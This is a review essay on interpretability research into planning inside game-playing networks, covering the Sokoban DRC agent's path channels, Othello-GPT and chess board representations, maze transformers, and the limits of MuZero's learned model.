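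Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their own DRC agent sometimes walks in a circle without prompting and without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first six steps, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced circles with an equal number of steps standing still, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. The circling therefore seems to give the network time to compute, though a minority of the circles may be accidents.

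### A plan in the activations

Behaviour like this could come from something other than a plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They trained a DRC agent and looked for two concepts that apply to each square of the board:

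- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each concept takes one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. The correct value depends on what the agent does in the rest of the level, so the researchers could label a position only after the level ended.

The main probes were 1×1 probes, which receive one layer's 32 activations at a single square. With five possible answers, such a probe has only 160 weights. It receives nothing from neighbouring squares, so it can't work out a route by itself. These probes did far better than probes of the raw board. Giving them the surrounding 3×3 squares barely helped, which indicates that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

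When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few ticks, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, a short route through a corridor appeared first, and then a longer one replaced it. The short route would have failed because the agent couldn't get behind the box to push it. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans, but their evidence is a set of selected examples.

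They also measured how plans change with thinking time. In 1,000 episodes, they held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved over those ticks. The agent began to benefit from thinking time early in training, at about the time the two concepts became readable.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. They added a probe's weights for one answer, such as "right", as a steering vector at a single square to make the network represent that answer more strongly there. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline,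 they used random probes with weights of similar size.

| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes clearly did better at every layer. But the random probes' success rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points at layer 3, so disturbing the short route must sometimes have been enough to redirect the agent. The levels were also simple. The researchers designed 25 for each kind of route and made eight versions of each by rotation and reflection.

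Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, on standard levels from the hardest set. Their probe for box movements predicted more than 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. They also edited activations at the square where the box or the agent stood, and checked whether it then moved in the new direction. On average, this worked in 49.3% of cases for boxes and 7.1% for the agent. Many of the failures with boxes came from directions that would have trapped the box, so the researchers also calculated a best-case score. They tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious trap, which gave 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

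When they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. One reason may be that they changed the plan at only one square and left contradictory information on all the others, whereas Bush and colleagues edited the whole short route.

### Path channels

A probe uses a weighted mixture of channels, but Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025, revised May 2026) that much of the plan is visible in single channels of the network from the 2024 study. They examined all 96 channels by hand and grouped them by what their activations track.

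| Group | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future movement of boxes in one direction | 20 |
| Future movement of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Future movement in two or more directions | 29 |
| The agent's next action, at its own square | 4 |
| The agent's next action, copied to every square | 4 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. A strong activation at a square in a "box down" channel means that the agent will push a box down from that square. (Some channels use negative values for this, and many are shifted by a square or two from the board.)

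Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term ones cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. In that case, a long-term channel holds the later push. The short-term channel for the earlier push suppresses the later push until the first box has gone through, and the later push then moves into its own short-term channel.

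To test whether the agent depends on these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues used a mild form of ablation. At each step, they deleted what a channel had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute its value from the current board. The channel could still respond to the current position but couldn't store a plan. Ablating the 59 path channels this way reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while ablating the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To control for group size, they also ablated 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the stored information the agent needs, though the others also matter.

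### How the weights build a route

Finding the plan in single channels allowed the researchers to examine the weights that connect those channels. Each layer computes several grids of numbers called gates. One of them is

o = tanh(Wₑ ∗ e + W₁ ∗ h₁ + W₂ ∗ h₂ + b)

Here e is an encoding of the board, h₁ is the output of the previous layer, h₂ is this layer's output from the previous tick, and b is a constant. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which multiplies the activations on the 3×3 squares around each square by a small grid of weights, called a kernel, and adds the results. The channel's output is o multiplied by a second quantity built from similar sums. Each square in a path channel therefore combines evidence from the board with the existing activations on nearby squares of other path channels.

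A route starts from the board term, Wₑ ∗ e. Its kernels activate a few squares next to each box, in the directions the box could go, and next to each target, in the directions a box could come from.

Plan-extension kernels then lengthen these fragments. If "box down" is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the square below, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel activates it at the square above, which lets a route grow from a target towards a box. Other kernels turn the route, for example by passing activation from "box down" to "box right". Kernels for going straight have larger weights than kernels for turning, so routes tend to turn only when they can't go straight. These kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, which is part of a world model, although nobody trained the network to predict positions.

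If nothing stopped them, the extension kernels would continue a route past the target or into a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues found that negative contributions at walls, targets and the squares of boxes cancel this spillover. These contributions come from the encoding of the board and from channels that mark fixed features such as targets.

The same kernels also remove bad routes. When a fragment ends at a wall, the wall's negative value spreads back along it one square at a time, just as positive values spread to build it. In a 20×20 test level, a route growing back from the target went straight on at a junction, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. Negative activation then travelled back and weakened the route at the junction, so the other branch took over and reached the box. When the researchers forced the wall's value to be positive, the network kept the bad route and tried to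 connect it through the wall.

They repeated this test across 512 levels, in places where a planned move had lost more than half its activation beside a negative square. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. They suggest that negative values have other uses in short-term channels, including competition between routes.

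Directions compete through a winner-takes-all mechanism. At each square, the short-term channel for a direction strengthens itself and weakens the channels for other directions, so a small advantage grows until one direction remains. Long-term channels don't compete this way, so a push planned for later can persist.

The network then turns the boxes' routes into actions. Its agent-movement channels copy each planned push to the square where the agent must stand and fill in the agent's path to that square. The next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square and pass it to the output.

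### An example with two equal routes

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach a target by two equally long routes, down then right or right then down. After the first tick, the board kernels have begun both routes from the box and from the target, and "box down" and "box right" have similar activations on the box's square.

Over the next few ticks, the straight kernels lengthen all the fragments and the turn kernels extend them around corners, while the negative signals stop them at the target and the obstacles. By the end of the second step, "down" has won the competition on the box's square because the weights make "box down" strengthen itself slightly more than "box right" does.

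As a made-up example of how this breaks a tie, suppose both channels start at 0.50. At each update, "down" gains 60% of its own value, "right" gains 50% of its own, and each loses 50% of the other's. After one update, "down" is at 0.55 and "right" is at 0.50. After four, they are at 1.03 and 0.21. The extension kernels then carry the result along both routes, reinforcing one and erasing the other.

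The researchers checked this by setting the kernels between the two channels to zero. The network then couldn't suppress the route that starts to the right, so both routes stayed active. This test is more informative than deleting a whole channel, because it removes one proposed interaction and produces the particular failure the explanation predicts.

### Why the channels have more causal effect than the probes

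Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels directly to make the agent take a different action. The table compares the success of these edits with the best-case scores for probes from 2024.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, every square | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
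| Probe direction for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for agent movement | 20.7% |

The two highest scores reveal little about planning, since those channels are the last stage before the output. The scores for movement channels matter more. Agent-movement channels scored lower than box-movement channels partly because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was.

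Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes scored lower because they also give weight to channels that merely vary with the plan. A probe is trained to predict accurately, so it uses any channel that helps. When researchers push activations in the probe's direction, part of the push goes to channels that don't affect the action.

Suppose a probe puts a weight of 1 on a channel that drives the action and 2 on a channel that only follows it. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by a given amount changes each channel in proportion to its weight. The second channel changes twice as much, and each unit of that change counts twice in the output, so it accounts for four fifths of the increase. The probe's output then indicates a new plan, but most of the edit is to a channel that doesn't affect the action.

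A representation can predict an agent very well and still be poor for controlling it, a problem McGrath and colleagues acknowledged with their AlphaZero probes. In this network, researchers can see the problem by comparing the probe with the channels. The comparison is convincing for the agent's movements, where the channels scored more than twice as high as the probe. For boxes, the gap is under four percentage points and the margins of error overlap, so the box probe was already close to what the network uses.

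### Other training runs and larger levels

An explanation of one network might describe features that arose by chance in its training. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC agents from different random starting weights and wrote a program to label their channels. On the original network, the program's labels for box and agent channels agreed fairly well with the manual labels (F1 score of 73.7%). F1 combines the share of labels that are right with the share of real cases found. Each new network had 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels. All had similar extension kernels, and most showed the expected pattern of self-reinforcement and competition.

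They also used the explanation to repair a failure. The agent trained on 10×10 boards, counting the outer walls, and its output layers accept no other size. The 2024 study had replaced those layers with a small probe for the next action, which let the rest of the network play on larger boards. The agent often failed on those boards because activation in the path channels faded as a route grew, so plans couldn't extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares.

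If the extension kernels are too weak for long routes, making them stronger should help. The researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state, W₁ and W₂ in the equation above, by a constant. The agent then solved a 40×40 level it had failed before, and zigzag levels up to 25×25 instead of 15×15. They give the constant as 1.4 in their main text. But in an appendix they credit the 40×40 solution to a factor of 1.2 and show a network scaled by 1.4 stuck in a loop on that level, so 1.2 is probably correct. At 1.4, the network couldn't abandon bad routes and its other activations became chaotic.

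This is impressive evidence for the explanation, because it changed the agent's behaviour far outside the training conditions without retraining. The evidence is less precise than it sounds, since the researchers scaled many weights besides the extension kernels. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, and they don't explain why.

### Is the agent a mesa-optimiser?

A mesa-optimiser is a learned system that itself optimises for a goal, which may differ from the goal it was trained on. Researchers worry about them because an agent that searches effectively for ways to reach the wrong goal could do more harm than one that follows fixed habits. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their agent proves the existence of mesa-optimisers that act in an environment. They cite its internal planning and the strength of activation in its path channels, which they regard as a learned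 value function. Targets raise this strength, obstacles lower it, and the winner-takes-all mechanism selects the route with the stronger activation.

These values also differ from the training reward. Every step reduces the reward, so the agent should prefer short routes because they are short. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes, 13 and 7 squares long, and left a gap of two squares in each. The network chose the longer one because its straight line of activation reached the target more strongly. When they widened the gap in the longer route to three squares, the network chose the shorter one. The agent normally takes short routes because they connect first, and nothing in the path channels seems to represent length as a penalty.

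The same experiment also weakens the claim. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC agent doesn't do this, because they couldn't find a value for each plan and thinking time didn't track the amount of work a standard search algorithm needed. The later study found that the network does represent competing routes, but it chooses between them by which activation is stronger at a square, and that strength depends on timing and on how straight the route is. The network doesn't appear to predict and compare the outcomes of complete plans.

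Whether this counts as optimisation depends on how broadly one uses the word. The agent constructs routes that connect boxes to targets, rejects blocked ones and acts on the rest. Bush and colleagues found that it forms such routes even in levels where the agent is missing from the board, which fits a learned goal of connecting boxes to targets better than a set of memorised moves. In some of those levels, however, the plan later vanished for no known reason. There is strong evidence that the agent is an implicit planner, but weaker evidence that it has a goal separate from the procedure that connects the routes. The known departure from its training reward is harmless.

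### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as partial reverse-engineering. They call the 21 unlabelled channels "not very useful", but they didn't ablate them separately from the other non-path channels, so the contribution of those 21 is unknown.

The labelled channels aren't fully explained either. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the future moves of the boxes and the agent. The average correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels and 0.51 for agent-movement channels, so more than half of the variation is unexplained even for the box-movement channels. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because a linear prediction misses rejected routes and gradual changes in activation. The kernels are also less tidy than the explanation suggests. Most individual kernels are shifted or have extra active squares,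 and the clear patterns appear when the researchers average many of them.

Some of the agent's behaviour is still unexplained. It sometimes saves steps by pushing one box part of the way, moving another, and then returning to the first, but the researchers don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change which plan it chooses, even when this doesn't affect the best route.

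## How far the successes depended on the networks and the games

The Sokoban agent is the best understood so far, and its design made it unusually easy to study. Its hidden state has the same layout as the board, so researchers know where to look for the plan at a particular square. AlphaZero's network, Leela and the maze network all have something similar. A supporter of built-in structure can therefore object that the analysis succeeded because the designers of these agents had already built in some structure.

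The table lists what the designers built into each one. A token is one item in the list that a transformer processes.

| Agent | Layout of the network | Other help from the designers |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Layers shaped like the board, with activations for every square | The rules of chess; training on the results of tree search |
| Leela | One token per square; each move scored from two squares | A code for each square showing which squares a piece could reach from it; a board turned towards the player to move; training on search results |
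| Maze network | Convolutional layers over an image of the maze | Little else |
| DRC | A hidden state laid out like the grid | Several rounds of computation before each action |

The layout of these networks is a structural prior that researchers relied on, although none of the networks contains a search procedure or a unit that a designer labelled with a concept.

Jenner and colleagues call Leela's tokens, which each represent one square of the board, their "inroad" because this layout suggested where to look for future moves. Bush and colleagues assumed that each position in the DRC agent's hidden state matches one square of the board, which let them use probes with only 160 weights. A probe that reads a whole layer would need 10,240, and its success would be weaker evidence about the agent. The maze group also relied on the layout to pick out the cheese channels by eye.

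Some of Leela's unusual features did not make it easier to interpret. Jenner and colleagues think the exact positional codes probably matter little, because the network passes them through a learned transformation before using them. Leela also has an unusual component, smolgen, that adjusts the attention weights using information from the whole board. They expect smolgen to make it much harder to work out how the network computes those weights, which they didn't study.

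### Help from the games

The games also helped. Chess has fixed rules, so a program can label hundreds of thousands of positions without human effort, and Stockfish supplied many of the concepts to test. Lichess puzzles have a single winning line, so Jenner and colleagues had one correct third move to look for. They point out that their probe could reach 92% accuracy only because the puzzles had unique solutions that Leela had found. In an ordinary position with several good continuations, even a perfect probe might have no single move to predict.

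Sokoban is convenient for a different reason. What happens on a square depends only on that square and its neighbours, so it was natural for Bush and colleagues to look for plans made of separate facts about each square. A plan to win a negotiation or keep a robot balanced doesn't divide into obvious parts like these.

To find out which of these advantages matter, researchers need to study networks that lack some of them. The networks in the next two sections lack a board-shaped layout, but they still deal with games and mazes that have exact rules.

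### Networks that learned from lists of moves

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where players can place a disc, and each token's representation started as random numbers. The model's design did not encode that the moves took place on a board, or that C4 is next to B4.

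The network, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, made an illegal top prediction only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a new network still had an error rate of only 0.02% when Li and colleagues trained it without any games that opened on C5, a quarter of all possible games.

They then trained probes to read the colour of each square. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Using a small neural network as the probe brought the error rate as low as 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, they altered its activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc. They compared Othello-GPT's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The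 edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. Li and colleagues had trained them to tell whether a disc was black or white, but the network records whether it belongs to the player about to move. The network represents a black disc on C4 as "mine" when Black is about to move and as "yours" one move later, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its reading at every move. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy rose to 99.6%. Adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier, more complicated edits had, leaving 0.10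 errors per position.

Leela's designers had built in the same way of labelling pieces, as the player's or the opponent's. Othello-GPT learned to label them this way on its own, which is direct evidence against the view that people must put a readable format into a network. But with a built-in format, researchers don't have to guess how the network labels pieces, and their first guess about Othello-GPT was wrong.

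The board doesn't account for everything Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the full board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. Editing the board still changed the predictions in these positions, with only 0.112 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network combines several ways of finding legal moves.

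Even when the board state can be read from a network, it also may not affect the network's moves. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier work found linear board representations even in networks with one layer and one attention head. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that shallow networks don't use the representation causally.

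### Does it work with human games?

The clean results come from networks trained on random games, which cover far more of the possible positions than human play does. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested Othello networks for consistency. A network that tracks the board should predict the same next moves after two openings that lead to the same board, and it should distinguish openings that lead to different boards. The network trained on random games did well on both tests. The one trained on real games did poorly and treated most pairs of equivalent openings as different, even though it had done well when researchers probed it for the current board. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network keeps one coherent record of the position.

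Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human Othello games. He trained networks on 120 times as many human chess games, 16 million in all. The networks predicted games one character at a time, so the name of a square was two tokens. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against Stockfish's weakest setting, which he puts at roughly 1300 Elo.

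Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. On an untrained network they identified 74.7%, a high figure because many squares are empty or easy to guess. Karvonen then picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, without changing the text of the game. If this removed the piece from the network's representation of the board, its next moves should be legal on a board without that piece. They were legal 92% of the time, compared with 40.5% when he left the activations alone. The edit also made other pieces less distinct, and the network sometimes moved pieces onto squares that were still occupied.

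These results show that a network can form an editable representation of the board without training on random games, at least with enough data. They don't settle the consistency problem, because probing individual squares doesn't test whether a network treats two move sequences the same way when they lead to the same position.

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) found that giving a network access to the board during training improved its performance when it had few games to learn from. Designers may therefore have a good reason to build in a board when data is scarce, even if a network could eventually learn one.

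*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that the Othello studies don't explain why a board representation appears, and that the recovered board applies only to the game in the training data. Both points are fair and limit how far the finding extends, but they don't undermine it.

A more serious limitation for this dispute is that these networks learned to predict text, not to earn rewards, and Othello-GPT wasn't trained to win. Researchers recovered the current position, which Leela already receives as input, so Jenner and colleagues call this work "orthogonal" to their own. It overcomes the objection that readable representations need a board-shaped network, but it doesn't show that researchers could find a plan in a network without that shape.

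### Mazes written as text

Maze-solving transformers come closer to planning, because they have to produce a whole route. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) wrote each maze as a randomly ordered list of pairs of connected squares, followed by the start, the target and the shortest path between them. The network had to continue the text from a marker at the start of the path.

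They trained linear probes to recover every wall of the maze from the activations on that one marker. In the best networks, the probes were more than 90% accurate, usually at the second layer. This evidence is only correlational, and not every network showed it. One of the two networks they studied closely had learned only mazes without forks, and probes found no clear map in it. It was also a weak solver, reproducing the exact route in 38% of small mazes without forks, while the other network did so in 82% of mazes with forks. In a wider comparison, some good solvers had no map that the probes could read, although the very best did.

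Attempts to change a network's route by editing along the probes' directions had failed. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, succeeded with sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into sparse features like those Lin and colleagues found in Leela. Their two networks of about 19 million parameters solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. Both stored each connection at the semicolon that follows it in the text. The second network used one feature per connection. The first used two, one for that connection and one that was active at every semicolon. Spies and colleagues think this explains the earlier failures, because a probe's direction would mix the two features and an edit would disturb both.

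The researchers added a connection by raising its feature to the highest value observed for it at every semicolon, and removed one by setting the feature to zero. They counted an edit as successful if the network then followed the shortest path through the altered maze. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. In the first network, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never did, but the removal test was unfair because the test mazes had to contain an extra connection to remove, and this network couldn't handle text longer than it had seen in training. It could sometimes use an extra connection when the researchers inserted it into the activations, but failed when they wrote the same connection into the text.

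The text format also had some structure. Every square had its own token and every connection ended with a semicolon, which gave the researchers an obvious place to search. Karvonen's networks read single characters, so they are a stronger test in this respect. The maze networks produced routes, but Spies and colleagues recovered and edited the map, not the calculation that turns it into a route.

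### Simpler agents and a less convenient game

Some of the best evidence for agents trained by reinforcement learning comes from the appendices to Bush and colleagues' paper. The DRC agent's repeated rounds of computation may strongly encourage planning, so the researchers also trained a version with nine layers and only one round per step, which is close to an ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2% of new levels, compared with 97.3% for the main agent. Probes could read its plan for the boxes at layers 6 to 8, and editing the plan redirected the agent. Edits to box routes worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, even though the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8.

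They also trained a 24-block residual network (ResNet) with no memory between steps. In a ResNet, a common design in image recognition, each block adds its results to its input. Probes for box movements improved up to about layer 10, and probes for the agent's own movements up to about layer 16. This would fit a network that first computes where the boxes should go and then how the agent can get behind them. In two of the four levels they illustrate, the network had a successful plan by the tenth layer. Editing the first layer was very effective at changing the agent's route.

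These results are preliminary, but they make it unlikely that planning depends on the DRC's recurrence. They don't address the objection about layout, because this ResNet kept a separate position for every square until the last few layers, whereas many ResNets shrink the image as it passes through.

Bush and colleagues also studied a DRC agent in a different game, their version of Mini PacMan. The agent moves through a maze eating food while ghosts chase it, and each level ends when the food is gone. The game is played on a grid, as Sokoban is, but the probe for the agent's direction that had worked in Sokoban detected little. After some experimentation, they could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. They couldn't tell whether the network represented only those visits or also represented the directions, spread over neighbouring squares.

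The probes' scores were fairly low, although the predicted squares often formed connected paths. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans as far as some nearby target, such as a pill or a ghost it can eat, rather than a fixed number of steps ahead. If so, their labels only approximated what the agent represents. In Sokoban, the end of the level was a natural horizon. Without one, the results were much less clear, even though the network had the same design.

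### Agents without a grid

Bush and colleagues believe their general procedure could apply to any agent: propose concepts the agent might plan with, probe for them, watch how they develop, and edit them. For Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, they suggest probing for the bricks the agent will remove over its next ten hits. But they expect that positions in the network won't match places in the world for some agents, such as fully connected networks that control simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each unit in such a network can draw on every unit in the previous layer, so no position corresponds to a particular place, and a probe would have to read the whole layer. The researcher would also have to decide what counts as a step in a plan when the actions are continuous forces on joints. Steering experiments on robots have had mixed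 results, and they don't resolve these difficulties because they aimed to change behaviour, not to recover a plan.

The objection about hidden structure is therefore partly correct. A general layout that matches the task made these agents much easier to analyse, and exact rules made the findings easier to check. But the layout is a much weaker prior than an explicit planner or a layer of named concepts, and researchers found plans in the DRC agent without either. In the Othello and chess networks, researchers could find and edit a representation of the current situation even without the layout. The evidence for plans still comes from networks with a position for every square, and Bush and colleagues say it "remains unanswered" whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

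## Where built-in structure misled interpreters

With a board-shaped layout, researchers know where in a network to look. Some designers build in parts that seem much more informative, such as a planner that records the futures it simulated, attention weights that show where information came from, or a scratchpad for intermediate reasoning. Several studies have found that what these parts do after training can differ a lot from what their names suggest.

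### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero searches with the rules of the game, so each node in its search tree is a real position. MuZero has no rules to search with, so it learns its own model. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its three networks:

- The representation network h turns the current observation s into a latent state, a vector of learned numbers: z⁰ = h(s).
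- The dynamics network g takes a latent state and an action a, and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward: (zᵏ⁺¹, uᵏ) = g(zᵏ, a).
- The prediction network f turns a latent state into action probabilities and a value: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(zᵏ).

The superscript k counts simulated steps. To plan, MuZero encodes the current observation once and then runs Monte Carlo tree search entirely in latent states. The dynamics network supplies the new nodes, and the prediction network evaluates them.

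During training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the first observation, and simulates K steps using the actions the agent actually took. The loss adds up three kinds of error over these steps:

L = Σₖ [ℓ(reward received, uᵏ) + ℓ(value target, vᵏ) + ℓ(search visits, pᵏ)]

In board games, the value target is the final result. In Atari games, it is the reward over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of later reward. The policy target is the share of visits that the tree search gave each action.

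No term in the loss compares zᵏ with the real situation after k steps. This is deliberate, because a model that predicts whole images needs a large network and uses much of it on details that don't affect the task. MuZero is trained only for value equivalence, so its model has to predict rewards and values correctly but doesn't have to reproduce the world's states. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each of them its true value. A model that is value equivalent for every deterministic policy is good enough for optimal planning.

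Suppose a taxi earns 10 for delivering its passenger and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The taxi is two steps from the destination, on either an ordinary street or a pedestrian one, and the designer forgot to penalise driving among pedestrians. If the taxi drives on, it earns 0 and then 10, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it waits one step first, the trip is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. These values are the same on both streets, so driving on is the best action on either one.

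The representation network could therefore give both streets the same latent state, say (0.4, 0.7), without increasing the loss. An overseer who inspected the search would find a node with a value of 9 and a plan to keep driving. No probe could recover which street the taxi was on, because the latent state would not contain that information.

### Two latent states for one situation

The loss allows MuZero to merge different situations but doesn't force it to. It also allows one situation to have two latent states. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) reports this in agents trained on MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to get up a hill. Two numbers, the car's position and velocity, describe the real state. The researchers gave the agent a latent state of four numbers and plotted it in three dimensions.

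The result was partly encouraging. The plot contained most of the real state space, bent and stretched, although MuZero had never trained to reproduce it. States that the car can easily move between were close together. The latent space also separated high-value and low-value states that are neighbors in the real state space but that the car can't move directly between.

The researchers then computed the latent states of one successful run in two ways. They first encoded every observation with the representation network, then encoded only the first observation and simulated the later states with the dynamics network. Both paths describe the same car making the same moves, but they didn't overlap, and the simulated path seemed to be in a completely different region. Repeated experiments gave the same result. The loss doesn't penalize this separation as long as the prediction network gives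 the right answers in both regions.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to read MuZero's plans with a probe. Researchers would normally train the probe on encoded observations, where they know the true state. But a plan consists of simulated states, and the probe might not work on them.

The agents could still act on their simulated states. In another test, de Vries and colleagues let the agents observe the car only once every few steps and simulate the steps in between. All of them kept solving the task with one observation every ten steps, and one version solved it even with no observations for 200 steps. The test used a single run of each version on tiny tasks, but it suggests that a model can be useful for control even when its states are hard to match to real ones.

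### Poor predictions for unfamiliar actions

He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model achieves value equivalence at all. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the real rewards r with the model's predicted rewards u:

error = |Σ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ − Σ γᵏuᵏ|, summed over k = 0 to h − 1

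For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon approached ten steps, or five in Breakout. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data.

The model was less accurate on unfamiliar behaviour. The researchers listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other games, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error grew as the sequences became less likely. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also inaccurate on the better policies that the same agents learned later, so a search using those models would have had trouble finding those policies.

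To measure how much the model contributes to planning, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and estimated values by random play inside the model. They also replaced the policy's probabilities with equal ones, so the search could freely explore any action. With equal probabilities, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It had some success in Cart Pole, but much less than the same search using the real dynamics. When they restored the policy's probabilities, the search improved on the policy alone by a limited amount in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and not at all in Breakout.

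The policy keeps MuZero's search away from areas where the model is wrong, a benefit that AlphaZero's designers didn't need to consider. MuZero's search, like Leela's, prefers moves to which the policy gives a high probability. The agent has often made those moves, so the model predicts their results fairly well. In Cart Pole, the researchers confirmed that lines explored with the policy's guidance had smaller errors than lines explored without it. An observer who sees only good play therefore has no sign that the model is wrong elsewhere.

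MuZero chooses its action from the visit counts in its search tree, so the tree accurately records how it chose, and an observer may be able to use it to forecast the next move. The tree is much less reliable for predicting what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, because the model's errors are largest for unlikely actions. Yet people often consult a plan to find out why an agent rejected an alternative. If the tree gives a left turn a low value, that may correctly explain why the agent went right, even if the left turn was actually good.

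### Decoding the search tree

To turn MuZero's latent states into pictures, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, changed how the agent trains. They added a decoder, a network that reconstructs the observation from the latent state, and included its errors in the loss:

L = L_MuZero + λ_d·L_decoder + λ_c·L_consistency

The consistency term penalises the mismatch that de Vries and colleagues had found between a simulated state and the encoding of the real observation at the same step. It was active only in the Atari games. The reconstruction term was active in all five games, with a weight of 1 in the board games and 25 in the Atari games. The pictures therefore come from agents whose training made their states easier to read, and the states of an ordinary MuZero agent could be harder to read.

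| Game | Decoded picture of the current state | After many simulated steps | Play with thousands of simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (9×9) | Accurate | Blurry by 20 steps | Better |
| Gomoku | A few misplaced, blurry stones | Blurry by 20 steps | Better |
| Breakout | Ball missing | Paddle and bricks blurry | Worse |
| Ms. Pacman | Moving objects unclear | Pacman and ghosts blurry | Worse |
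| Pong | Ball blurry | Ball and score blurry | Unchanged |

During training, the agent simulated only five steps ahead, and in the Atari games the pictures became much worse beyond that point. They were also worse for situations from early in training, which the final agent rarely met.

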